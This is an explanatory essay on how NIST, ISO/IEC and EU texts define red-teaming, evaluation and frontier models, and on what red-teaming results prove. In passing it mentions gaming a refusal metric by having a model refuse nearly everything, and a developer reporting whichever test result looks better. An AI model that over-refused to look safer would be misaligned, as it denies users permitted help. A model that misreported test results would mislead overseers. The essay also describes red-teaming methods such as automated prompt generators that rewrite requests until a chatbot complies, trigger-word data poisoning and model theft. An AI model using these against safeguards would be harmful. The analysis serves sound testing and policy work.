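# How NIST, ISO/IEC and EU documents define red-teaming, evaluation and frontier models

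## The documents, and what a definition does in each

Standards bodies, government agencies and legislators have written official definitions of AI terms such as "red-teaming", "evaluation", "capability" and "frontier model". Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's faults. Evaluation is a looser term, which official texts use for a set of tasks, the activity of testing or a judgement based on tests. A capability is, roughly, something a model can do, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Researchers still disagree about exactly what each term covers, but drafters had to define them anyway because test reports, contracts and legal duties need terms with clear limits.

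The most relevant texts are publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, and the European Union's AI Act with its related guidance. A company can ignore a NIST definition without breaking any rule, but if it ignores an ISO definition, it may breach a contract that cites the standard. A company that misreads a definition in the AI Act may fail to perform duties the Act imposes on it.

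### NIST publications

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has no power to regulate AI companies, so its AI guidance is voluntary, and many of its AI publications circulate as drafts for public comment. NIST's wording gains force only when another agency writes it into a purchasing contract, a legislature copies it, or a company promises to follow it.

NIST's glossary, described in *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), is an odd case because its compilers set out to collect meanings and "not to declare one specific meaning for identified terms". Work began in early 2022, and by that autumn the list had grown to about 500 terms. Each term had room for up to five definitions, with a separate column for legal ones. The team drew first on NIST's own publications, technical standards, journals and textbooks, and then on preprints, journalism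 and websites. Where they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one.

Given that goal, it is a little surprising that more than half the terms have only one definition. Atherton and colleagues reported 511 terms with at least one definition and 218 with at least two, which leaves 293 with exactly one. A single definition does not mean that the field agrees on a term. The spreadsheet's only entry for "evaluation" comes from a software-engineering vocabulary and contains two different senses. The spreadsheet has three entries for "red-team". On its web page for the *Glossary*, NIST still offers the spreadsheet as a beta version and promises a final release at a later date.

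Lane (2026) defined "evaluation" in a footnote to *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a contractor's report that NIST published. She observed that people often use "evaluate" and "assess" interchangeably, but "in this document" she used "evaluation" to mean a periodic, objective assessment of a project, programme or policy, as distinct from the evaluation of AI systems. A reader who searches NIST's publications for "evaluation" can therefore find a definition that has nothing to do with evaluating AI models. The report's front matter adds that its contents do not necessarily reflect NIST's views, which is a reason to check who wrote a document before calling its wording "the NIST definition".

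### ISO/IEC 22989 and the substitution rule

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards through committees of national delegations. Lane took the usual definition of a standard from an older ISO/IEC guide, which describes it as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Because a standard requires consensus, an entry in an ISO vocabulary records what the delegations could accept and need not reflect research findings.

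ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, is a standard that defines terms and describes concepts. Its scope clause allows it to be used in developing other standards, so a vague definition can spread to many of them. The list of terms begins by limiting the definitions to "the purposes of this document", but a later standard that cites a definition applies it beyond those purposes.

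The foreword refers to the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the drafting rules that ISO and IEC committees must follow. Under those rules, a definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence. For example, ISO/IEC 22989 defines test data as "data used to assess the performance of a final model". Substituting that definition into "The laboratory lost its test data" makes the sentence clumsy but preserves its meaning. The substitution fails in "Artificial intelligence wrote this letter", because the standard defines artificial intelligence as "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". That entry covers only the discipline, as the introduction to the standard acknowledges. The standard defines the systems themselves in a separate entry, "AI system".

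The rule also exposes circular definitions. If the drafters had defined artificial intelligence in terms of AI systems, and AI systems in terms of artificial intelligence, a reader who kept replacing each term with its definition would never finish. They avoided this by defining an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for objectives set by humans, and by moving the mention of AI techniques into a note below the definition.

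Substitution tests only a definition's form, so a definition can pass without settling what the term applies to. ISO/IEC 22989 defines "performance" as a "measurable result". If that phrase replaces "performance" in the definition of test data, the sentence is still grammatical, but it no longer indicates which results matter.

The standard has more formal weight in Europe than its voluntary status suggests. According to the European foreword reproduced in the Slovenian standards institute's edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the European committees CEN and CENELEC adopted the 2022 text unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. The national standards organisations of 34 countries had to make it a national standard and withdraw conflicting ones by December 2023. These obligations fall on standards organisations, not on AI developers. The Slovenian edition uses a corrected version of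 the ISO text from December 2025. A notice in the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, would add "foundation model" (a model that people can use for, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks) to the vocabulary. National bodies voted on the draft until November 2025. According to its cover, no one may refer to it as an International Standard before publication.

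### The EU AI Act and the texts around it

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. The definitions in Article 3 determine when the duties in later articles apply. Article 3(63), for example, defines "general-purpose AI model", the legal category for models of significant generality. The duties for this category, which include keeping technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy, apply only to companies that place such a model on the EU market.

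AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, defines a higher class of general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of models in this class have additional duties, including model evaluation.

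Several texts with less legal force accompany the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how it interprets the Act's terms. This matters a good deal to companies the Commission supervises, but the Court of Justice of the EU gives the authoritative interpretation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also of July 2025, is voluntary, and a provider that signs it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. European standards can go further and give a company a legal presumption that it conforms with the requirements they cover, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal; adoption by CEN and CENELEC is not enough.

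As a result, two official definitions of the same term can be current in one country. In Germany, the national standard uses the wording of ISO/IEC 22989, in which an AI system works towards "human-defined objectives", while a directly binding regulation allows the objectives to be "explicit or implicit". A system that has picked up an objective from its training data, without anyone having stated it, easily fits the legal definition but fits the ISO one only if "human-defined" is read loosely. Only the legal definition determines a German company's duties, but its engineers may well write their documentation in ISO's terms, and whoever reads it for the regulator will need to notice the difference.

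### Kinds of definition

Definitions serve several purposes, and it is unfair to judge a definition written for one purpose by the standard of another. The simplest purpose is to report usage. A dictionary that defines "fortnight" as two weeks records what English speakers mean by the word, and it would be wrong if it gave ten days. Most entries in the NIST glossary report usage less directly, by recording how an earlier source used the word.

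A stipulative definition states how a word will be used in a document. Lane's footnote on "evaluation" is an example. Machine-learning engineers use the word differently, but that does not make her definition false, because she made no claim about their usage. A stipulative definition can only be useful or harmful, and hers is useful in a report about public programmes but would be harmful in a manual for testing chatbots.

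Other definitions sharpen a vague concept that people already have. Suppose a magazine runs a prize for short stories and rules that a short story has fewer than 7,500 words. Everybody already agreed that a story of 2,000 words is short and a novel of 100,000 is not, so the rule only settles the cases in between. It would be a poor rule if it excluded stories that every reader calls short, because a sharpening definition, unlike a purely stipulative one, has to fit existing usage. The exact cut-off is still a choice, and 7,400 words would have worked as well.

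An operational definition fixes a concept by the procedure used to detect or measure it. For example, a laboratory might define "mathematical reasoning" as the share of problems that a model solves on one particular test. Anyone can reproduce that number, but the laboratory can no longer ask whether the test measures mathematical reasoning well, because a model that had memorised the answers would, by definition, count as reasoning perfectly. People who build tests avoid this problem by separating the score from the construct, which is the abstract property that the test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct.

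Legislators also use definitions to decide whom a rule applies to. A legal scoping definition of this kind fails if it covers people the rule was not meant for or leaves out people it was. Matching ordinary speech and being scientifically neat matter less. The compute threshold in Article 51 is an example. An authority can check it without a theory of what makes a model powerful, and a company can estimate it before training ends. The legislators do not seem to have confused the threshold with the concept. Under the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission is to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", which would make little sense if "high impact capabilities" simply meant passing the threshold.

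Real entries combine these jobs. ISO/IEC 22989 defines general AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". A note below the definition records that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. The definition stipulates a meaning, and the note reports a different common usage. Quoting the definition without the note makes a drafting choice look like a fact about the word.

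### Settling, obscuring and distorting

A definition may settle, obscure or distort a question that researchers are still arguing about. These three terms need fairly strict conditions, or they only express approval or disapproval. Each describes a definition's effect on a particular question. For example, the same wording can settle who must notify the European Commission and obscure whether a model is dangerous.

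A definition settles a dispute if it decides the contested cases, the parties accept it or are legally bound by it, and no other disagreement remains. To test for remaining disagreement, both sides can restate their positions without the disputed word. If they now agree on everything, they were arguing about the word, and the definition resolves the dispute. These conditions are easier to meet in law, because a statute can settle who owes a duty whether or not a company agrees.

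A definition obscures a question when the disagreement remains after being restated, but people treat it as settled. One sign is that somebody cites the definition, or a result obtained under it, as the answer to the question. Another is that two groups accept the same wording but apply it to different cases. Vague wording does not obscure a question if nobody treats the question as settled.

A definition distorts a question when it steers research towards what the definition counts, at the expense of work that bore on the question itself. Showing this requires evidence of which tests people ran, published or dropped after the definition appeared, and some reason to think that the definition was the cause. An incentive to follow the definition is grounds for worry, but it is only a risk of distortion until somebody shows that people responded to it.

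The general-AI entry is a convenient test case. Two engineers disagree about whether a chatbot that translates, drafts contracts and writes code is AGI. One says yes because of its range, and the other says no because it cannot do everything a person can. If they agree on how it would perform at every task they can think of, both find that performance satisfactory, and both accept the ISO entry, then the entry settles their dispute in favour of the first engineer, though neither has learned anything about the chatbot. But suppose the second engineer expects it to fail on unfamiliar problems and the first does not. They would still disagree if neither used the word "AGI", and only testing will resolve that disagreement. If the first engineer cites the standard and declares the matter closed, the definition has obscured the question. If their employer stops testing unfamiliar problems and adds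 many easy tasks from different fields, because the entry counts breadth, the definition has distorted the testing.

The trial also reveals a weakness in the entry. The definition sets no level for "satisfactory", so two people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a system meets it. The entry can settle their dispute only if they already agree on what level is satisfactory.

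### Which document defines what

The table shows which of these concepts the two vocabularies, the draft amendment and the AI Act define. "Top class of models" means any category for the most capable or most consequential models.

Clauses 3.1 and 3.2 of ISO/IEC 22989, which cover general AI terms and data terms, do not define red-teaming, evaluation or capability. The standard may define them in its other clauses, which list terms for machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. The draft amendment's new definitions include none of the three. The amendment does define "foundation model", but by whether people can readily adapt a model to many tasks, not by how it ranks against other models, so a small, old model can qualify.

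| Document | Red-teaming | Evaluation | Capability | Top class of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-3 glossary (voluntary, beta) | Three definitions, under "red-team" | One entry with two senses | One entry, not specific to AI | Nearest entry: artificial general intelligence, with three definitions |
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 (voluntary standard), clauses 3.1 and 3.2 | No entry | No entry; "evaluation data" is a synonym for test data | No entry; "performance" is nearest | No entry; "general AI" is nearest |
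| ISO/IEC draft amendment (2025, unpublished) | No new definition | No new definition | No new definition | No rank; adds "foundation model" |
| EU AI Act (binding) | No definition in Article 3 | No definition in Article 3 | Only "high-impact capabilities", Article 3(64) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, Article 51 |

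## What the official definitions of red-teaming include and leave out

Red-teaming began as a military exercise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term's popularity in the United States to Cold War simulations in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Specialists in physical and computer security adopted the terms, and AI developers then borrowed "red-teaming" from cybersecurity. Most official AI definitions drop part of the original meaning. Several make the adversary optional or leave it out, and none requires anyone to defend the system during the test.

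### The cybersecurity sense

NIST's glossary of computer-security terms, which is separate from its AI spreadsheet, takes its definition of *red team* from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems. It defines a red team as an authorised group of people who "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities against an enterprise's security posture". The group aims to improve the organisation's security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A related entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, adds that the defenders typically have to hold out "over a significant period of time", in a realistic operational setting and under established rules. The entry for *red team exercise* requires real-world conditions and an attempt to compromise "organizational missions or business processes".

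Suppose a bank hires such a team. One member phones the help desk, pretends to be a branch manager who has lost her password, and uses the new password to reach the payment system. This tests the bank's software, its help desk, and whether its security staff notice the intrusion. A scan of the payment system alone would have missed the help desk's mistake.

Some security definitions are broader. A 2019 glossary from the University at Albany counts "any activities involving the simulation of adversary decisions or behaviors" as red-teaming, as long as somebody measures the results and uses them to improve defences. Analysts who work out what a smuggler would do next can therefore be red-teaming without breaking into anything. They still have to simulate an adversary, though, and the glossary warns against "mirror-imaging", the mistaken assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's worldview,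 values and goals. The need to think like somebody with different goals is a good reason to treat red-teaming as a skill of its own.

### How the adversary became optional

Later US documents copied their definition of AI red-teaming from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and notes that testers often work in a controlled environment and together with the AI's developers. It adds that red-teaming is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods" to find problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

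The order uses "often" and "most often" to describe how red-teaming is done, so a test can meet its definition without an adversary, a dedicated team, a controlled environment or any help from the developer. The test only has to be a structured search for flaws or vulnerabilities in an AI system. A methodical check of whether blind people can use a chatbot with a screen reader would qualify, though most people would call it accessibility testing.

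The order's definition does not require adversarial methods, but readers tend to treat them as a requirement. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a report on a workshop held four months after the order, paraphrases the definition as a structured testing effort "using adversarial methods". Yet researchers on one of the workshop's panels asked whether red-teaming should involve an adversarial approach at all or should focus on uncovering flaws. The order had not settled that question, and the workshop's conclusions called for a functional definition.

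NIST then shortened the definition in its guide *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024), which keeps the sentence about a structured testing effort and drops the one about adversarial methods and examples. NIST's online entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the shortened version and cites the guide, so the wording is still in use although the order it came from is no longer in force.

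This cut changes little about the role of an adversary, which was already optional, but it makes it less clear what counts as a fault. Suppose a model gives accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The full order covers this under risks "associated with the misuse of the system". NIST's shorter version covers it only if an accurate answer can be a "flaw" or a "vulnerability", and an engineer could reasonably argue that the model is working as built.

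Elsewhere in the guide, NIST seems to use "red teaming" in a narrower sense. It lists several forms of code testing that developers can use for AI models, including unit testing (checking one small piece of a program at a time), penetration testing, red teaming and adversarial testing. ISO requires that a definition in its own vocabularies can replace the term it defines. NIST does not have to follow this rule, but applying it here shows an overlap, because "a structured testing effort to find flaws" also describes unit testing and most of the other items in the list. The guide's glossary has no entry for adversarial testing, so a reader cannot work out how it differs from red teaming.

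Other US government documents describe red-teaming as still evolving. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, in its AI lexicon, calls AI red teaming an "evolving term" for "any of a number of specific testing exercises for finding vulnerabilities or bugs". It says a red team "may" adopt adversarial methods, so these are optional here too. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the voluntary profile for generative AI numbered AI 600-1, also describes a practice without setting strict conditions for it. According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, NIST treats red teaming as an evolving practice, usually in a controlled environment, for identifying adverse behaviour, understanding how it can occur and stress-testing safeguards. NIST also cautions that the quality of the findings depends on the team's expertise and composition. This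 advice is sensible, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular test was red-teaming.

*AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems", so a third party must do the evaluation for it to count. The post places red teaming within test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the established framework for checking whether software is reliable and fit for its purpose. Spring and Bawa argue that AI systems are software and that software has always had safety risks and unpredictable behaviour, so AI testers should build on four decades of TEVV experience.

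CISA's post is fairly persuasive about TEVV, but its definition of red-teaming doesn't mention an adversary. The post gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software could carry out operations in the wrong order, which led to several deaths in the 1980s with no attacker involved. Under CISA's definition, if a modern machine of this kind used AI, an outside laboratory's test for the same flaw would count as red-teaming, but an attack by the manufacturer's own security team would not. The post also seems to use the term in its older, adversarial sense when it lists "red teaming" among the security services CISA provides.

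### Human testers, guardrails and prompts

A newer NIST report, AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025), defines red teaming much more strictly. It covers the pilot of NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), and its glossary applies only within the report. The glossary defines red teaming as human testers using "adversarial prompting or stress testing" to find out whether an application keeps to its guardrails. It separates this from "model testing", which uses a fixed set of prompts, and from "field testing", in which people use the application as they might in ordinary life.

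Following their instructions, red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner suggest ingredients that a user could not eat, and a travel planner confidently state false information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Each task was a harmless stand-in, with plot spoilers, for instance, representing private or dangerous information.

In this glossary, a guardrail covers both the information that an application may share and the information that it must withhold. An application therefore fails if it refuses a permitted request, and a tester succeeds by tricking the television guide into withholding harmless facts about an actor. This is unusual, since discussions of red-teaming mostly concern models that give away too much. A company that counts only harmful answers could make its model look better by having it refuse nearly everything.

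The definition leaves out harm that no guardrail covers. If the meal planner insulted a user but correctly avoided nuts, it would not have violated its dietary guardrail. NIST partly covers this gap by asking testers, in its questionnaire, whether they produced harmful outcomes outside the original scenario.

CSET had criticised this focus on prompts two years earlier. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, the White House co-hosted a contest in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, mostly by typing requests that might make them misbehave. CSET argued that red-teaming had come to mean "prompt hacking", which leaves out most of what an attacker might do to an AI system. An attacker might steal the model, take data through a connected plug-in, or tamper with the training data so that a trigger word changes the model's behaviour. Defining red-teaming as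 prompt hacking also excludes AI systems that do not take written instructions. CSET pointed out that this definition favours safety (less harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors).

This criticism fits AI 700-2 better than it fits the executive order. The order defines an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI, so a test that found an unprotected server holding the model would count as red-teaming. CSET also noted that some companies were already doing more than prompting. Google's published account of its red-teaming included attempts to copy a model, and NVIDIA's account covered the whole development process.

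The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its July 2026 best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deals mainly with tests that measure what models can do. The guide excludes "safeguard or 'red-team testing'" from its scope, which it describes as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities".

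The guide thus treats testing a model's safeguards and red-teaming it as the same thing. It also accepts that some red-team testing can be automatic, such as refusal testing, which checks whether a model declines requests it should decline. A refusal test can consist entirely of prompts written in advance, and AI 700-2 would call such a test "model testing". The United States belongs to the network, so American evaluators may well use both documents.

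### Adversarial testing in EU law, and an unfinished ISO text

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mainly uses the term "adversarial testing". Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of their model evaluation, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Annex XI, which lists what these providers must put in their technical documentation, mentions red teaming only as an example of adversarial testing, which may be internal or external. Article 3 defines neither term. The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter also treats red-teaming as one kind of adversarial testing, and includes it among several methods of model evaluation.

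The EU's arrangement differs from NIST's guide, which lists red teaming and adversarial testing as separate items. A provider could therefore run an adversarial test without calling it red-teaming and still meet Article 55. The Act requires the test to be adversarial but doesn't explain how to recognise whether it is, so what the test must contain is less clear.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter of the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Reproducibility is harder to show with human red-teaming, because a good red-teamer adapts to each answer and two attempts rarely produce the same conversation. A fixed list of prompts is far easier to repeat, so providers could be tempted to prefer lists. That would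 be a distortion in the sense defined earlier, but so far it is only a risk. Providers could also reproduce the red-teaming procedure rather than the conversation, for example by giving a second team the same instructions, access and time.

ISO and IEC have not published a definition of AI red-teaming, but in April 2025 they registered a project for a technical specification on the subject, TS 42119-7. According to its scope, the specification will provide "technology-agnostic guidance for conducting red teaming assessments on AI systems" of all types, so it will cover more than language models. It will also contain definitions, ways of identifying risks and "attack vectors", methods for planning and running tests, and procedures for reporting the findings. The mention of attack vectors suggests that the drafters have an adversary in mind. But the scope also calls for alignment with ISO's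 software-testing standards where appropriate, and it does not specify whether a test must involve an adversary to count as red-teaming.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 is at stage 20.00, which means that the committee has registered it in its work programme. In late August 2026, DIN, the German standards institute, still listed it as *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, where AWI stands for "approved work item". Another unfinished specification, TS 42119-8, will build on it. According to ISO, TS 42119-8 will cover the quality of text-generating AI systems, with safety as part of quality, and will use methods "including red teaming". A loose definition of red-teaming in TS 42119-7 would therefore carry over into TS 42119-8.

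### The wordings side by side

The table covers the published wordings precise enough to compare. A dash means that the wording sets no condition.

| Document | Who tests | What they test | Adversary | Faults sought | Access | Developer's part | Controlled environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's cybersecurity entries | Authorised group of people | An organisation and its systems | Required | Ways to compromise security, missions or business processes | — | The organisation's defenders take part | No; real-world or operational conditions |
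| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Most often a dedicated team | AI system | Most often | Flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful outputs and misuse risks | — | Often collaborates | Often |
| NIST SP 800-218A and online glossary | — | AI system | — | Flaws and vulnerabilities | — | Often collaborates | Often |
| NIST AI 700-2 | Human testers | Application that uses generative AI | Adversarial prompting or stress testing | Broken guardrails, including wrongful refusals | Through conversation | Submits the application | Yes, in the pilot |
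| CISA post by Spring and Bawa | Third party | AI systems | — | Safety and security problems | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | Internal or external testers | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Required but undefined | Systemic risks | — | Must conduct and document the testing | — |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | — | AI systems | Required | Vulnerabilities | — | — | — |

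The table's column for access is nearly empty, and none of the AI definitions sets a minimum. This is a serious gap because a person who can only type into a chat window runs a very different test from one who can inspect the model's internal numbers. At the Carnegie Mellon University workshop, Hoda Heidari, a professor there, proposed that organisers specify what access testers have and ask whether the testers' resources realistically match those of a potential adversary. She noted that some researchers consider outside access too weak for a rigorous evaluation.

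Cybersecurity teams want real-world conditions because they are testing the defenders too, whereas the executive order describes testing in a controlled environment. A controlled environment can, for example, keep dangerous biological instructions produced in a test from becoming public. But a controlled test of the model alone cannot show whether the company's staff would notice a suspicious customer and close the account. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red-teaming to acceptance testing, the final check before a customer takes delivery of software. It argues that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, because threats and users' behaviour keep changing.

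The blue team's role has changed as well. In the older exercises, the blue team defended while the attack was under way. Heidari included "blue-teaming" in her proposals, but it takes place after the red-teaming and finds ways to reduce the risks identified.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer can choose from four tests for a chatbot. The first is an automated prompt generator, which writes a request, reads the chatbot's answer and rewrites the request until the chatbot complies. The second is a public contest like the one at DEF CON. In the third, a biologist on the developer's staff spends two weeks finding out whether the chatbot's answers could help somebody make a weapon. In the fourth, the developer gives the chatbot a fixed set of 500 harmful prompts and counts the refusals.

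| Document | Automated prompt generator | Public contest | In-house weapons expert | Fixed harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's cybersecurity entries | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST SP 800-218A and online glossary | Yes | Yes | If dangerous knowledge is a flaw | Yes |
| NIST AI 700-2 | No | Yes, if there are guardrails to break | Only if the expert attacks guardrails | No |
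| CISA post by Spring and Bawa | Only if a third party runs it | Yes | No | Only if a third party runs it |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if aimed at systemic risks | Probably, if aimed at systemic risks | Probably | Unclear |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Yes | Yes | Only if the expert probes for vulnerabilities | Yes, as refusal testing |

These answers are interpretations of the wording, since no court or agency has ruled on the cases. The cybersecurity entries exclude all four because none involves imitating an attack on an organisation's security. The executive order's definition covers all four if they are properly planned. A developer that did these four things could therefore truthfully say it had red-teamed its chatbot under the order, even though a traditional red-teamer would not recognise them as red-teaming.

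The glossary in AI 700-2 covers human red teamers and field testers, and "model testers" that consist of fixed prompts. It leaves out automated generators, which invent new prompts as they run. The omission did not affect the pilot, which used no such program, but it would matter to anyone who reused the definition, because such programs already exist. At the Carnegie Mellon workshop, Heidari reported that language models had served as the red team in some of the exercises her group had studied.

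Of the four, the contest fits the definitions of red-teaming most easily, but under the EU's rules, whether it counts depends on its tasks. At DEF CON, participants tried to make models give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and reveal a fake credit card number. Either task is hard to describe as a test for systemic risk, which in the AI Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A contest about attacks on power stations would be much more likely to qualify.

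The definitions apply different criteria to the in-house expert. CISA's wording excludes the biologist because she works for the developer. AI 700-2 does not exclude her on that basis, but it requires an attempt to break guardrails. If she is studying a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what information it can provide, there may be nothing for her to break. The international network has a separate category, "expert capability assessment", which fits that work better. Yet checking whether a model could help to make a weapon is one of the tests governments care about most, and the executive order's definition was broad enough to include it.

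NIST's 2024 guide counts the fixed prompts as red-teaming, but its 2025 glossary does not. The two definitions do not contradict each other, because NIST limits the newer one to the report in which it appears. Still, a developer free to call both methods "red-teaming" could publish whichever result looked better. In the pilot's example results, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk, the meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 3.39 with red teamers, while the travel planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 with red teamers. With only one application per task, these results do not show that either method generally gives higher risk scores.

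### How broad should the definition be?

A definition of red-teaming can be broad in the faults it covers, from stolen data to insulting answers, or in the methods it allows, from imitating a spy to running a list of prompts. CSET described the sense that means prompting a model as "narrow" because it leaves out attacks on the rest of the system, but that sense covers many harms that no security team would have looked for.

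One argument for a definition that covers more faults is that AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. A recruitment assistant, for example, might rank women below equally qualified men even when the employer uses it exactly as intended. A definition that required an attacker would leave this out, whereas the executive order expressly included discriminatory outputs. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how red-teaming became a way to identify "problematic model behavior" in industry, regulation and public life. With an aim that wide, somebody has to decide what is problematic. Security specialists are not obviously the right people to decide that for everybody else, and a public contest lets other people take part.

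Definitions that allow more methods have a practical advantage, because testing techniques change faster than official texts. AI 700-2 names human testers and has no category for the prompt generator. The executive order required no specific method, so it could include techniques invented later.

Those who prefer a narrow definition worry that people will no longer be able to infer anything definite from the term "red-teaming". A customer who hears that a company has "red-teamed" its product probably imagines that skilled people tried hard to break it. Under the broad definitions, the company may only have run a list of old prompts. CSET warned that a testing requirement would be open to wide interpretation if regulators confused red-teaming with AI testing in general and agreed on no common definition. When NIST asked for comments on its work under the order, the Hacking Policy Council,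 an industry group concerned with security research and the disclosure of software weaknesses, also stressed the distinction between security and non-security testing, according to *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (Mitchell, 2024).

Another reason to keep the adversary in the definition, unrelated to marketing, is that an opponent can notice a weak answer and push on it, while a fixed test uses the same questions however the model answers. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* points out that even with an opponent, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. If nobody has played the opponent, finding no weaknesses is even weaker evidence that there are none.

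A law could define red-teaming narrowly without reducing testing. It could require red-teaming by people or programs that adapt their attacks, and separately require tests for discrimination and other harms in ordinary use. The recruitment assistant would still be tested, but under a more accurate name. This seems better when drafters are free to write both requirements. The executive order instead used "red-teaming" to cover discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse. If its definition had required an adversary, the drafters would have needed a second term for faults that appear without one.

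## What a red-teaming result is evidence for

NIST's 2024 guide describes red-teaming as a search for flaws. The glossary in NIST's 2025 report describes it as a test of whether applications stay within their guardrails, which sounds more like a measurement. Neither document explains the difference, and developers often report the results of a search as a percentage, as though they had measured how faulty the system is.

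Suppose a health inspector goes straight to the darkest corner of a restaurant kitchen and finds a mouse. She has proved that the kitchen has mice, but she cannot estimate how much of it they have reached, because she picked the corner where she most expected to find one. Checking 50 randomly chosen spots would have let her make that estimate, but she might easily have missed the mouse.

### Finding a fault and finding none

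As CSET noted, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming used to find weaknesses as a kind of "existence proof". This use is meant to produce examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen ones, rather than to count anything.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, bugs often escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the team was to find the fault if it was there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its chatbot has a certain fault. If the red team finds faults of that kind 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 17%. If the team finds them only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only slightly, to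 about 47%.

Developers rarely know these detection rates. They can at least report who searched, for how long, with what access and in which areas, so that readers can roughly guess the rates.

### Turning a search into a percentage

The usual figure is the attack success rate, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls "a standard metric", but researchers use the term for different quantities. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot independently succeeds with probability 0.01. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A researcher who counts successful attempts will report an attack success rate of about 1%. Another, who gives each forbidden request 100 attempts and counts the requests that succeed at least once, will report about 63% for the same chatbot.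 The higher figure is more relevant if attackers have plenty of time.

The number of attempts is not enough to convert one figure into the other, because the calculation also assumed that every forbidden request had the same 1% chance of being answered on each attempt. Another chatbot might always answer one forbidden request in a hundred and never answer the other 99. Its rate per attempt would also be 1%, but 100 attempts at each request would still get answers to only 1% of the requests. The second researcher would therefore report 1% for this chatbot and 63% for the first.

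A test that finds no failures can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that the tester chose the trials at random. Suppose she draws 300 conversations at random from a chatbot's ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still fail in 10,000 of them without exceeding that bound.

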